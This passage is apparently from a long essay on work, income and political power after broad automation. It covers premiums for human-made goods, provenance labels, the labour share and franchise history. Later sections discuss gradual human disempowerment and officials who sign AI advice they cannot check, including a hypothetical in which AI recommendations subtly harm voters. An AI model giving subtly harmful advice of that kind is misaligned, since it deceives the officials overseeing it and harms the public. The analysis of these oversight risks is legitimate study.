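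People with high rank have a different weakness. A champion can refuse to play and a famous guest can refuse an invitation, but their standing depends on the opinions of people who can admire someone else instead. Organisations that award titles can often take them away. Scarce rank brings in income mostly when it comes with something else that people want, such as a skill or a property.

Ordinary people might instead gain leverage from their power to give or refuse recognition. Emerson's rule that power comes from the other side's dependence suggests that the public has power over a rich person who longs for its admiration. Bottan and colleagues' results support the idea that looking successful to others matters a great deal. But Frank argues that people compare themselves mainly with those near them. For a billionaire, those may be other billionaires, whose opinions don't depend on how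 the public feels.

Being despised has also had practical consequences. Employees leave a boss they despise, customers avoid the firm, and officials find reasons not to help. These consequences matter only to someone who needs employees, customers and officials. Someone whose factories, guards and assistants were all machines might still enjoy being admired, but would lose little else if the admiration stopped.

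## Will buyers keep paying more for work known to be human?

A billionaire with machine servants might still want a human doctor or singer. Imas's forecast for work after broad automation depends on such wants. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas points out that people once knew the weaver who made their shirt and the baker who made their bread, and that the maker's reputation was part of what they bought. Industrial production separated the product from its maker, so someone who buys a phone today doesn't care who assembled it. If automation makes such products very cheap, Imas expects people to spend more on human-made goods and services, which Imas calls the relational sector.

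This sector could include many more people than ballerinas and other performers. Imas told Patel that performers are the wrong example because most jobs combine many tasks. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients, and machines could take over everything except telling patients their diagnosis. If patients will pay extra for a person to do that part, the job belongs to the relational sector. The same could be true of tutors and financial advisers.

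Imas's main business example is Starbucks. Coffee is easy to make by machine, and for several years the company automated more of the work and tried to run its cafés with fewer people. It then decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per café and rolling back automation. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer.

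Starbucks chose to add workers when it could have removed them, but it changed several other things at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much customers value a human barista. Comfortable seats would be just as pleasant in a café run by robots, and extra staff also shorten the queue. A better test would measure how much more customers would pay at a café with people behind the counter than at an equally fast and comfortable one without them.

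### What people pay when the money is real

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. Results from experiments with real money are more mixed.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half learned that an AI had written it, and the rest believed that Brown had. Those who knew rated the story noticeably lower, especially for authenticity. Everyone then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing, to read the ending. The two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Even among the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing, offers were about the same in both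 groups.

People halfway through a story may want to read the ending no matter who wrote it, so the result might not apply to people choosing a book. The readers also made their offers in private, whereas some book buyers like others to see them supporting a writer.

Imas and a co-author, Mandel, found a premium for human work. In the experiment that Imas described to Patel, people made binding offers for an art print and learned whether a person or an AI had made it. They offered much more for the human print when only one copy existed, but offers for it fell a lot when there were 500 copies. Imas attributes the drop to the loss of a connection with the artist, and said that the number of copies made no difference for the AI print. According to summaries of the experiment, however, exclusivity added 44% to the value of the human print and 21% to that of the AI print. Both accounts can be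 true only if the 21% was too small to distinguish from chance.

Even a 44% premium would not persuade many artists to make just one copy. An artist who could sell a single print for 14.40 could instead sell 500 prints for 10 each and earn 5,000. Unless buyers who want to feel a connection with the artist pay far more for it, most of what they find on sale will be less personal.

A larger experiment found no premium. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, asked amateurs and creative professionals to design simple computer games with an AI coding agent. They also had an AI design games on its own. Buyers could offer up to $1 to play one of the games for at least a minute instead of a basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals' games also did worse than the AI's, though the professionals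 had predicted that their games would sell for 17 cents more.

To find out whether buyers cared about the designer, Conlon and Schwardmann told only some of them who had designed each game. Across all the studies, buyers who didn't know valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones, and buyers who did know valued them 6.0 cents more. The difference between the two groups is well within chance. Telling some buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

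The human-designed games were a weak example of human-made goods, because their designers had also used AI and the buyers knew it. Buyers also never met the designers and played each game only briefly. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that a preference might appear if buyers and makers knew each other. But many creative jobs depend on anonymous work of middling quality, and the results are discouraging for those jobs.

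Lane, Pickard and Walker had already reported similar indifference in 2025, after laboratory auctions of artworks. In a planned follow-up, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), about a thousand people in Britain can bid up to £12 for art prints or mugs with haiku on them. The researchers expect bidders to offer less when they know that an AI made the picture or poem.

The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found that 102 people choosing between two pictures preferred human art, but 250 people rating pictures on a scale did not reliably show the same preference. A Columbia Business School summary of related research suggests that artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI art. A market full of AI art might therefore make human work more attractive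 to some buyers.

But artists who use AI themselves could lose that advantage. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people undervalued work with an AI label even when the AI had only helped a human artist. If patients felt the same way, they might pay little extra for a doctor who only delivered a machine's diagnosis.

People may judge advice differently from art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people resist algorithms for tasks they consider subjective but welcome algorithmic advice in some other areas. It also reports that AI labels make music less appealing, although songs credited to AI artists now attract millions of listens, according to ArtsJournal (2025). The best evidence on actual payments concerns cheap entertainment, while Imas's argument depends more on care, teaching and advice. A human provider may matter more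 in those services, because a patient or pupil can know the same doctor or teacher for years.

Buyers seem to prefer human work in some existing markets and accept AI substitutes in others. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a survey of art galleries in which only 15% had received questions about AI art from collectors, and many of those collectors did not buy any. However, Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research suggesting that AI output substitutes for human work in ordinary commercial images. Fortune (2026) gives two possible reasons why AI-made apps were less popular on an online marketplace. Customers may value a human contribution, or inexperienced people may be using AI to make worse apps. If the second reason is right, the preference for human-made apps should fade as AI improves.

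### How buyers could check who made something

Buyers will pay a premium for human work only if they believe a person did it, and they often can't tell by looking. Chen and colleagues analysed a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures. The median person got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Sellers of human work therefore need to offer provenance, meaning evidence of who or what made a thing and how.

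One method is a signed record attached to the file. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. For a photograph, it works like this:

1. The camera computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture.
2. It attaches a record of when and how it took the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key.
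3. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry for later changes, including any use of AI.
4. The viewer's software computes the hash again and checks the signatures against a list of trusted issuers.

This makes it hard to change a signed picture without leaving evidence. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and some websites delete it when they process an upload, so a missing record proves nothing. A cheat can also use a signing camera to photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen and get a valid signature for the photograph. The record covers only what happened to a file in participating devices and software. If a novelist retypes a chatbot's chapter, the record may show a person typing but can't show where the sentences came from.

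"Human-made" labels usually depend on the maker's promise that a person did the work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has introduced its own label for books, according to WordDisk. In a typical scheme, the maker signs an agreement and receives permission to use a mark. The labelling organisation can withdraw that permission if it discovers a lie, but lies are hard to discover. Suppose a label adds 5 to the price of a book that sells 1,000 copies. A dishonest author gains 5,000, so if the chance of getting caught is 2%, the penalty has to exceed 250,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

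The organisation could ask for drafts or a video of the work in progress. But AI can produce drafts too, and the checks take time that honest artists would rather spend on their work. McLennan, in *It's Getting Expensive to Prove You're a Human Artist*, writes of a "verification panic". Purdue University describes a proposal to use copyright or patent protection as the certificate, because buyers will pay more for protected work if they know that protection requires human involvement. The government office would still have to find out whether an applicant had used AI.

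Proof of personhood instead checks whether a real person is behind an account. Someone enrols by showing an identity document, having their eyes scanned or meeting people who are already members. The system checks that they have not enrolled before and gives them a digital credential. They can then prove to a website that they hold one, in some systems without revealing their name. This can stop one company from posing as a million fans, but a real person can still post an AI's work. People could also rent out their credentials, though they would probably earn very little because billions of others could do the same.

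Buyers get the most convincing evidence that a person is doing the work by being in the same room. Someone at a small concert or seeing a doctor in person doesn't need a certificate that the singer or doctor is human, at least until robots can pass for people. But the concert audience still can't tell whether the singer wrote the song.

Catalini and colleagues expect reliable provenance to earn rents. If it does, much of the income might go to whoever runs a trusted register, because artists who can't prove their work is human without it would have to pay what the operator charges.

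### What happens when buyers can't tell

De Cooman's *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* applies a well-known model of the used-car market to art. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a print they knew to be human and 40 for one they knew to be AI-made, but can't tell them apart. If half the prints are human, buyers offer the average, 70. An artist who needs 80 to cover time and materials stops selling. Once all such artists have left, only AI prints remain and the price falls to 40. Some buyers would still pay 100 for a human print, and some artists would make one for 80, but they don't trade because buyers can't tell which prints are human.

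De Cooman uses *Salvator Mundi* to show how much provenance can matter. The painting sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy of a Leonardo, then for $450 million in 2017 after experts attributed it to Leonardo himself.

The model assumes that buyers are suspicious and lower their offers. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that many buyers would believe what they wanted to. Test-takers judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. Even among those with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% had an AI-made favourite. In every opinion group, between a third and two-fifths had an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made.

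Nobody bought anything in that test, but it suggests how the premium could survive without supporting any artists. If people assume that any work that moves them must have been made by a human, the owner of an AI system can collect the human premium without lying, as long as sellers don't have to disclose the use of AI.

Some customers want disclosure. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that the image platform Pinterest let users filter AI content after months of complaints, and that McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement after a backlash. Brands of clothing, cookware and other goods now advertise their human-made content. But many of the complaints at Pinterest concerned pictures that linked to ad-filled websites, so some users may have cared more about avoiding spam than about supporting human artists.

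### Will people have time for one another?

Better provenance would not help if people preferred to spend their time on something else. In the essay for Forethought, Trammell puts this objection into a formula. Suppose someone spends a fraction L of their time on a human-made good, such as a performance, and the rest on machine-made ones. K is the quantity of machine-made goods and N is their quality. The person's wellbeing is

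(1 − L) × N × (1 − e^−K) + L.

Time with the performer is worth 1, and the same time with machines is worth N × (1 − e^−K). If K is 3 and N is 1, time with machines is worth about 0.95, so the person spends all their time on the performance. If N rises by 10%, time with machines is worth about 1.05, and the person spends no time on the performance.

This sudden switch comes from Trammell's assumption that every hour with people is worth the same. The first hour of company in a day is probably worth more than later ones. Suppose the first hour is worth 3, the second 2 and the third 1. If an hour with machines is worth 1.5, the person gives up only the third hour. At 2.5 they also give up the second, and at 3.5 the first. The switch is more gradual, but human company still disappears if machine experiences keep getting better and human ones don't.

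Trammell applies the same reasoning to anything else that limits consumption. Each human-cooked meal uses up appetite that a tastier and healthier machine-cooked meal could have satisfied, and hand-made furniture takes up room in the house. Technology can also improve the experiences that humans provide, as modern sound equipment has done for concerts, but Trammell sees no reason why it would improve them more than it improves those that robots provide.

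The objection is strongest for entertainment. It is weaker for medical diagnosis, because the patient has to spend time hearing the diagnosis either way. Hearing it from a doctor need not take longer than hearing it from a machine, so the patient can choose a person without giving up time for other things.

Patients' time becomes a problem again if doctors are to keep their present hours. Suppose a doctor works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them talking to patients. If machines do the other 32 hours of work, patients would have to spend five times as long talking to doctors as they do now to keep every doctor in full-time work. Some would welcome longer visits, but most would rather use the time for other things.

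Imas's main reply to Patel was that people are different from horses. A rider wanted to get somewhere, so a car could replace the horse. But if a patient wants comfort from another person, replacing that person takes away part of what the patient is paying for. Imas accepts that the argument fails if this preference is too weak, if it exists in too few kinds of work, or if new machine-made products keep drawing money away from human work.

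Trammell compares human identity to a brand like Coca-Cola, which could not stop rivals from taking much of its market. The comparison seems fair for anonymous work, since game buyers cared little about the designer. It is less convincing for a friend or a family doctor, who knows the person and shares memories with them. But AI systems can also remember people, and nobody yet knows whether a lifetime of using them would weaken the wish for a human.

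### How the money would reach workers

Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of American GDP, so spending on human-made goods would have to grow enormously to replace today's wages. Imas's wider definition of the sector gives a larger starting point, but patients now pay doctors mostly for medical skill. If a machine makes the diagnosis, the person who delivers it may not need a medical degree. Many more people could then do the job, so pay would probably fall. Imas gave Patel the example of American telephone operators, who lost their jobs to automatic exchanges between 1920 and 1940 and found lower-paid work with other employers.

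Patel also raised the problem that money leaks out of the human economy. People buy services from one another, but they also buy machine-made food, medicine and energy. Machines can build other machines without ever buying a human-made coffee. Workers as a group therefore depend on what the owners of machines spend on them. Suppose all spending on human services becomes wages. The table shows labour's share of income for different spending habits:

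| Share of income that owners spend on human services | Labour share if workers spend 50% of their income on human services | Labour share if workers spend 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 17% | 50% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Workers can raise their share by buying more from one another, but spending 90% of their income this way would leave little for everything else. The owners' tastes matter more as their wealth grows. A lot of people could make a living from human company if rich owners came to spend a tenth of their income on it, but few could if the owners reinvested nearly everything in machines.

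The wages might also go to very few people. In the essay for Forethought, Trammell notes that a handful of top entertainers could keep the labour share from vanishing while everyone else's wages shrank relative to the economy. Suppose human-made goods bring in 10% of national income, everyone works making them, and the most successful 1% earn half of that income. The other 99% share 5% of national income, so each earns about a twentieth of the average income.

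A well-known artist can earn a large premium even when machines do much of the work. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that a Christie's auction of AI art brought in $728,784, and that one work by Refik Anadol accounted for $277,200 (38%) of that.

Recordings and prints favour stars because one person can serve millions of customers. Care, teaching and conversation spread the money more widely because even the most popular nurse can work only so many hours. Buyers who insist on exclusivity, as in Imas and Mandel's experiment, would also leave more sales for lesser-known artists.

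Competition from people who work for pleasure could still keep pay low. In the game experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann found that 80.7% of designers were at least moderately proud of their game and 81.0% would pay to have it on a public website. If broad automation gives people more free time and some other income, many may make music or teach for free.

### What human performers could refuse

Billions of people can provide human company, and they could charge a great deal for it if they all acted together, but they compete with each other. Suppose a client values an evening with a human musician at 100 and an evening with a machine at 70. If all musicians, and everyone who could learn to play well enough, joined one union, they could charge nearly 30 more than the machine costs. Without a union, any musician who asks for much more than an equally good rival loses the booking, because the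 client loses almost nothing by hiring the rival.

Long relationships give individuals more leverage. If a child loves a particular nanny, the parents can't just hire the next person on a list, and the same is true of a doctor who has treated a family for twenty years. Such a person can ask that household for better pay or more respect, but has no similar leverage over anyone else. Very few people, such as the most famous singers, can embarrass a government by refusing to perform.

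People who are wanted only for pleasure also can't get more for their company than the pleasure is worth to the buyer. In the bounded-utility example, human-made goods take 99% of spending when machine-made goods are very plentiful, yet losing all the human-made goods would reduce a person's wellbeing by only about 6%. A rich client might pay a huge sum to keep the musicians playing, but probably wouldn't give up control of a company or a government for it if that control mattered more to the client than music. By contrast, when today's workers strike, their employers can lose the income that supports everything else they want.

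Companions can sometimes influence powerful people without threatening to leave. A trusted doctor or tutor spends hours with a client, and the client may change their mind out of friendship. But only the few people whom the powerful choose to have around them have this influence, and only while they are welcome. People in jobs that the law reserves for humans are in a different position, because someone who needs a judge's signature can't get it from a machine, even if they would prefer the machine's company.

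## Can political authority stay in human hands when states no longer need human labour?

A judgment needs a judge's signature because the law requires one, even if a machine could write a better judgment. A legislature could give software the same power at any time. Political authority, like a taxi licence, is scarce because the law limits who can hold it, but voters help choose the people who decide whether to keep that limit.

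### What the law reserves to humans

Democracies reserve votes, elected office and jury service for humans, usually adult citizens. Many of these rules are older than computers. The US Constitution sets no qualifications for federal judges, presumably because its drafters took it for granted that judges would be people.

Newer rules deal with machines directly. European Union data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects. In 2026 California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, though the governor had not yet signed it when *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) described it in mid-September. Delaware, the legal home of most of America's largest companies, requires company directors to be human (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How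 to Count AIs*, 2026). Licences protect some professions too. Imas told Patel that clients need a lawyer partly because someone has to hold the licence and take responsibility for the work.

Owning property requires legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own buildings and sue people but generally can't vote. (The City of London is an exception of sorts: firms there appoint voters for local elections, and larger workforces get more of them.)

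Several American states have moved to deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in 2026 with a law that excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The state's House passed it by 93 votes to 2, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems nonsentient. It would also bar them from owning property and ban organisations from giving them management or staff roles, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

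The large majorities that passed these laws suggest that reserving rights to humans is popular, but so far it has required almost no sacrifice. A later majority could repeal the laws if keeping them required large sacrifices.

Argentina's government, by contrast, proposed a bill for "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run without human shareholders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). The corporations could hold assets and sign contracts. Even the most autonomous kind would have needed a human representative for some acts and a human founder with unlimited liability for its initial obligations. In August the government retreated further by making a responsible person mandatory, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

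Arbel and colleagues propose a compromise, the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Courts could fine the company, and the AI systems would have a reason to obey the law because they need its money and computing power to pursue their goals. A-corps that managed their resources badly would run out of money and disappear, but this would also favour companies that are good at gathering resources, whatever they use them for. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and want natural persons to stay in control.

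### Why elites shared the vote

Between 1832 and 1928, a series of reforms in Britain extended the vote from a small minority of men to nearly all adults. People who already had political power had to agree to each one. Economists and historians disagree about why they agreed, and their explanations have different implications for a world where machines do the work.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could calm unrest by promising poor people money, but they had a strong incentive to stop paying once the unrest ended. The vote made the promise believable because it gave them a say over taxes even when there was no unrest.

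Suppose a successful revolt would give poor people 20 a year, and the elite can hand over at most 50 in a year when a revolt is possible. If a revolt is possible one year in ten, the payments average at most 5 a year, so people will revolt unless they get the vote. If a revolt is possible every other year, the elite can pay 40 each time, an average of 20, and keep all its power. Oddly, the model therefore predicts that people who can often threaten the elite may get fewer political rights than people who rarely can.

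Evidence supports both parts of the argument. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) found that English constituencies closer to the rural riots of 1830–31 gave more support to reform in the next election. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower and colleagues, 2018) studied the local assemblies that Russia created in the 1860s and found that peasants got fewer seats in districts where unrest had been more frequent, as the model predicts.

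Machine policing would weaken this threat. If it cut a revolt's chance of success to one in ten, revolting would be worth only 2 a year on average. The elite could then keep the peace by paying 20 in one year out of ten, without giving anyone a vote. Strikes would lose their force too. In 1893 Belgian workers won the vote for all adult men through a general strike, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. A similar strike would do little if machines kept the factories and trains running.

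Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) offer a different explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*: many of the people who already had the vote gained from sharing it. Suppose ten men can vote in a town that can spend 100 on either handouts or a sewer worth 12 to each of them. A candidate can beat a rival who promises the sewer by promising about 16.7 each to any six voters. But the handouts average only 10 across all ten voters, so as a group they would be better off with the sewer. If 90 more people get the vote, a candidate has to divide the 100 among at least 51 voters, which gives each less than 2, so promising the sewer wins more votes.

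Lizzeri and Persico point to rising spending on sanitation and other services in nineteenth-century British towns. But Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2010) found in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis* that giving the vote to more taxpayers of modest means could hold spending down.

This mechanism doesn't depend on anyone's labour, so it might survive automation, but it requires the rich to need the same services as everyone else. If machines gave each of the ten men clean water at home, the sewer might be worth only 3 to them, and they would have no reason to share the vote. They would still share a climate and the risk of epidemics with everyone else.

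War is the third common explanation. Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) describes how rulers who needed soldiers and taxes had to bargain with the people who could provide them. Britain's 1918 reform fits this account. It gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over, lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. Rulers with robot armies and revenue from taxes on machines would lose both reasons to bargain.

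None of these explanations covers every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war or a threat of revolution. Adam Przeworski (2009) compared reforms around the world in *Conquered or Granted?* and concluded that poor men mostly won the vote through unrest, while women mostly got it when parties expected to gain from their support. Parties could still compete for votes in an automated economy, as long as elections decided who governed.

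### Do rights outlast the need for people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and armies, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Even dictators need guards. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to educate their people and strengthen the rule of law, which helped to bring about democracy two generations later. AI could replace citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials in the same period, which no earlier technology has done. Governments that live on oil can already become less responsive because they don't need their people's taxes.

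Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, so losing them may be the most serious part of this. Suppose a president who has lost an election needs ten army units to stay in power, and each has a one in five chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If machines reduce the number of human units needed to three, the chance that all of them obey rises to 51%, and with one unit it is 80%. Real units watch one another, so one refusal could start a mutiny or a show of loyalty could prevent one, but fewer people would be able to refuse if machines did most of the work.

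The main reply is that constitutions, habits and elections can outlast their original cause. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) links the huge armies of the past to railways, and their decline to weapons that strike accurately from a distance. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975.

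This evidence is encouraging, but the rich democracies it covers had become less dependent on their people in only one way. All of them still needed their people as workers and taxpayers.

Written rights have also failed while people were still needed. Louisiana had more than 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after a new state constitution introduced literacy and property tests. The US Constitution still banned racial discrimination in voting, and the state's farms still depended on Black workers. But those workers couldn't easily strike together, and the officials and courts that could have protected them did not. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, opened *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) with James Madison's doubt that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", are enough to restrain power.

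Habits protect rights because officials, soldiers and judges expect one another to follow the rules. Machines that replaced them would have to be designed to follow the rules too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes building AI agents that obey human laws. A robot army that refused to keep a defeated president in office might be a better safeguard than human soldiers. But whoever could change its instructions could remove the safeguard everywhere at once.

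### Would AI-run states beat the others?

In the interview with Patel, Trammell called the rules that keep legislators, judges, jurors and some professions human "transitional". People have organised their politics in many ways, from small bands of hunter-gatherers to empires. If an AI-run political system were much more efficient than the alternatives, Trammell expects it would probably outcompete them.

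How quickly that could happen depends on how much human decision-making slows a country down. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and one grows more slowly because humans have to approve its major decisions. If that lowers its growth from 3% to 2.8% a year, the faster country needs more than 350 years to become twice as rich as the slower one. If it lowers growth from 30% to 20%, the faster country needs about nine. Broad automation could therefore make human approval a much greater disadvantage than it is now, especially in a war, when a few minutes might matter.

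A country can automate its administration without abolishing elections. Voters already leave interest rates to central banks and the design of bridges to engineers. An election every four years takes little time, and voters could still choose a government's aims while machines worked out how to achieve them. Competition between countries would put more pressure on slower procedures, such as jury trials and parliamentary scrutiny of each law. Countries could agree to keep these, though each would need to trust the others not to cheat.

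*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that competition would push all humans out of power. If AI systems reliably do what people want, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful assistants what was likely to happen. They would have strong reasons to cooperate, and the group would be small enough to do it. The essay accepts that most other people could lose their influence, and guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is ten times more likely than the disempowerment of everyone.

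That is a good argument about presidents and chief executives, but everyone else has little reason to be reassured by it, because authority could stay in human hands for centuries and still belong to only a few dozen people.

### When officials sign what machines propose

Officials can also keep their posts while losing control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A minister who approves whatever the civil service recommends keeps formal authority but leaves most of the real authority to the civil service. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI in the same way, for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

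Suppose a minister signs 200 decisions a week on an AI system's advice and has time to study five of them, chosen at random. If two of the 200 each week subtly harm voters' interests, the minister will find one about every 20 weeks and sign roughly 40 in the meantime. Checking the most important decisions first would help, and so would advice from several independent systems. California's dismissal bill raises a similar problem. It would require an employer that relies mainly on software to have a human corroborate the result, but a manager with five minutes per case may do little more than sign.

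*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, whose own judgment is often selfish or incompetent. It suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. This could make voters much better informed, but it would give the companies that supplied the AIs a lot of influence.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether humans should hand authority to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once the cars are clearly safer. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief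 executive, Dario Amodei, who had favoured turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to have "agency over the future". Ball told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

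Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern but thought that letting it drive cars or design cancer drugs was clearly desirable in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

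All of these executives publicly support humans keeping the final say, but they also sell systems that make decisions for people. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is clear for a cancer drug. It is much less clear for setting bail, awarding benefits or choosing military targets, because these are both tasks and acts of governing. The term "human agency" doesn't settle those cases either, because it doesn't specify which decisions a person has to make or how well that person has to understand them.

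### Why votes are different from other scarce goods

Votes do unusually well on three of the four tests of leverage. Politicians need them to win office, the law allows no substitute, and an election lets millions of people withhold support on the same day without a union. Landowners and musicians have no such way to act together. Votes do much worse on the fourth test, security against seizure, because keeping the vote depends on the people and machines that enforce election results.

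Owners of the other scarce goods also rely on political authority, because the state enforces their claims. If owners of valuable land lost their political rights, they would depend on the goodwill of people who still had those rights.

The vote is also the only one of these goods that most adults hold in equal amounts, and that would change if they could sell it. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and a state budget of 100 billion, or 10,000 per voter. One vote has almost no chance of deciding an election, so a voter who needed money might sell it for 50. A buyer could then get a majority for about 250 million and control the budget. Legal bans and the secret ballot prevent this, the latter because a buyer can't check how the seller voted.

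People who have lost their wages may be more willing to trade political rights for a secure income, and a government could offer everyone this trade at once. For now, voters still have jobs as well as votes. Imas told Patel about research by Andy Hall suggesting that even a two-point rise in unemployment completely changes the political mood. If automation is gradual enough for people to notice, they may have some years to demand stronger protections while employers and armies still need them.

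## What happened to landowners and other privileged classes once they were no longer needed?

Several classes in the past kept their property and much of their political power for a time after new technology, trade or armies had made them unnecessary. The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the example of Europe's landed aristocrats to argue that owning today's capital will not keep humans in charge. When the Industrial Revolution began, the aristocrats owned most of Europe's capital and controlled most of its governments. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, so they seemed well placed to own the new economy. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or vanished as a political force, in many countries without a revolution.

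Millidge gives several reasons. Capital changed form, and knowing about land was little help in choosing between railways. Aristocrats could not buy a share of everything either, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily invest in. Even owners of something industrialists needed often could not charge much for it. Suppose a field earns 100 a year as farmland, and a mill on it would earn 1,000 before rent. A landlord who knew this and owned the only suitable field could ask for nearly 1,000. But landlords understood farming better than milling, and a mill owner with three suitable fields to choose from could rent one for little more than 100.

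Newcomers reinvested the gains they kept, so the old owners' share of total wealth shrank even when their own fortunes grew. Millidge adds that shareholders have limited control over managers, and would have less if AI systems ran companies in ways their human owners didn't understand. As in Restrepo's model, a shrinking share doesn't have to mean poverty. Millidge thinks a moderately rich person today may live better than a medieval lord.

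### British landowners lost power before they lost their money

In 1870 Britain's landowners were the richest and most powerful aristocracy in Europe, according to a London Review of Books review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*. The economic historian Eric Jones notes that estates of more than 10,000 acres covered a quarter of England.

Railways and steamships then brought in cheap grain from the American prairies. The price of wheat fell from about 56 shillings a quarter in 1877 to 23 in 1894, and farm rents fell by roughly a quarter on average, as Ricardo's theory would predict when good new land comes into use. Debt made this worse for some families. Suppose an estate collected £10,000 a year in rent and paid out £5,000 in mortgage interest and allowances to relatives. If the rent fell by a quarter, the owner's income would halve, from £5,000 to £2,500.

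Landowners were losing their hold on government at the same time. Ministers opened most of the civil service to competitive exams in 1870 and stopped the sale of army commissions in 1871. In 1889 elected councils took over the running of the counties from unpaid magistrates, most of whom were landowners. In 1894 a Liberal government introduced a new death duty with a top rate of 8%.

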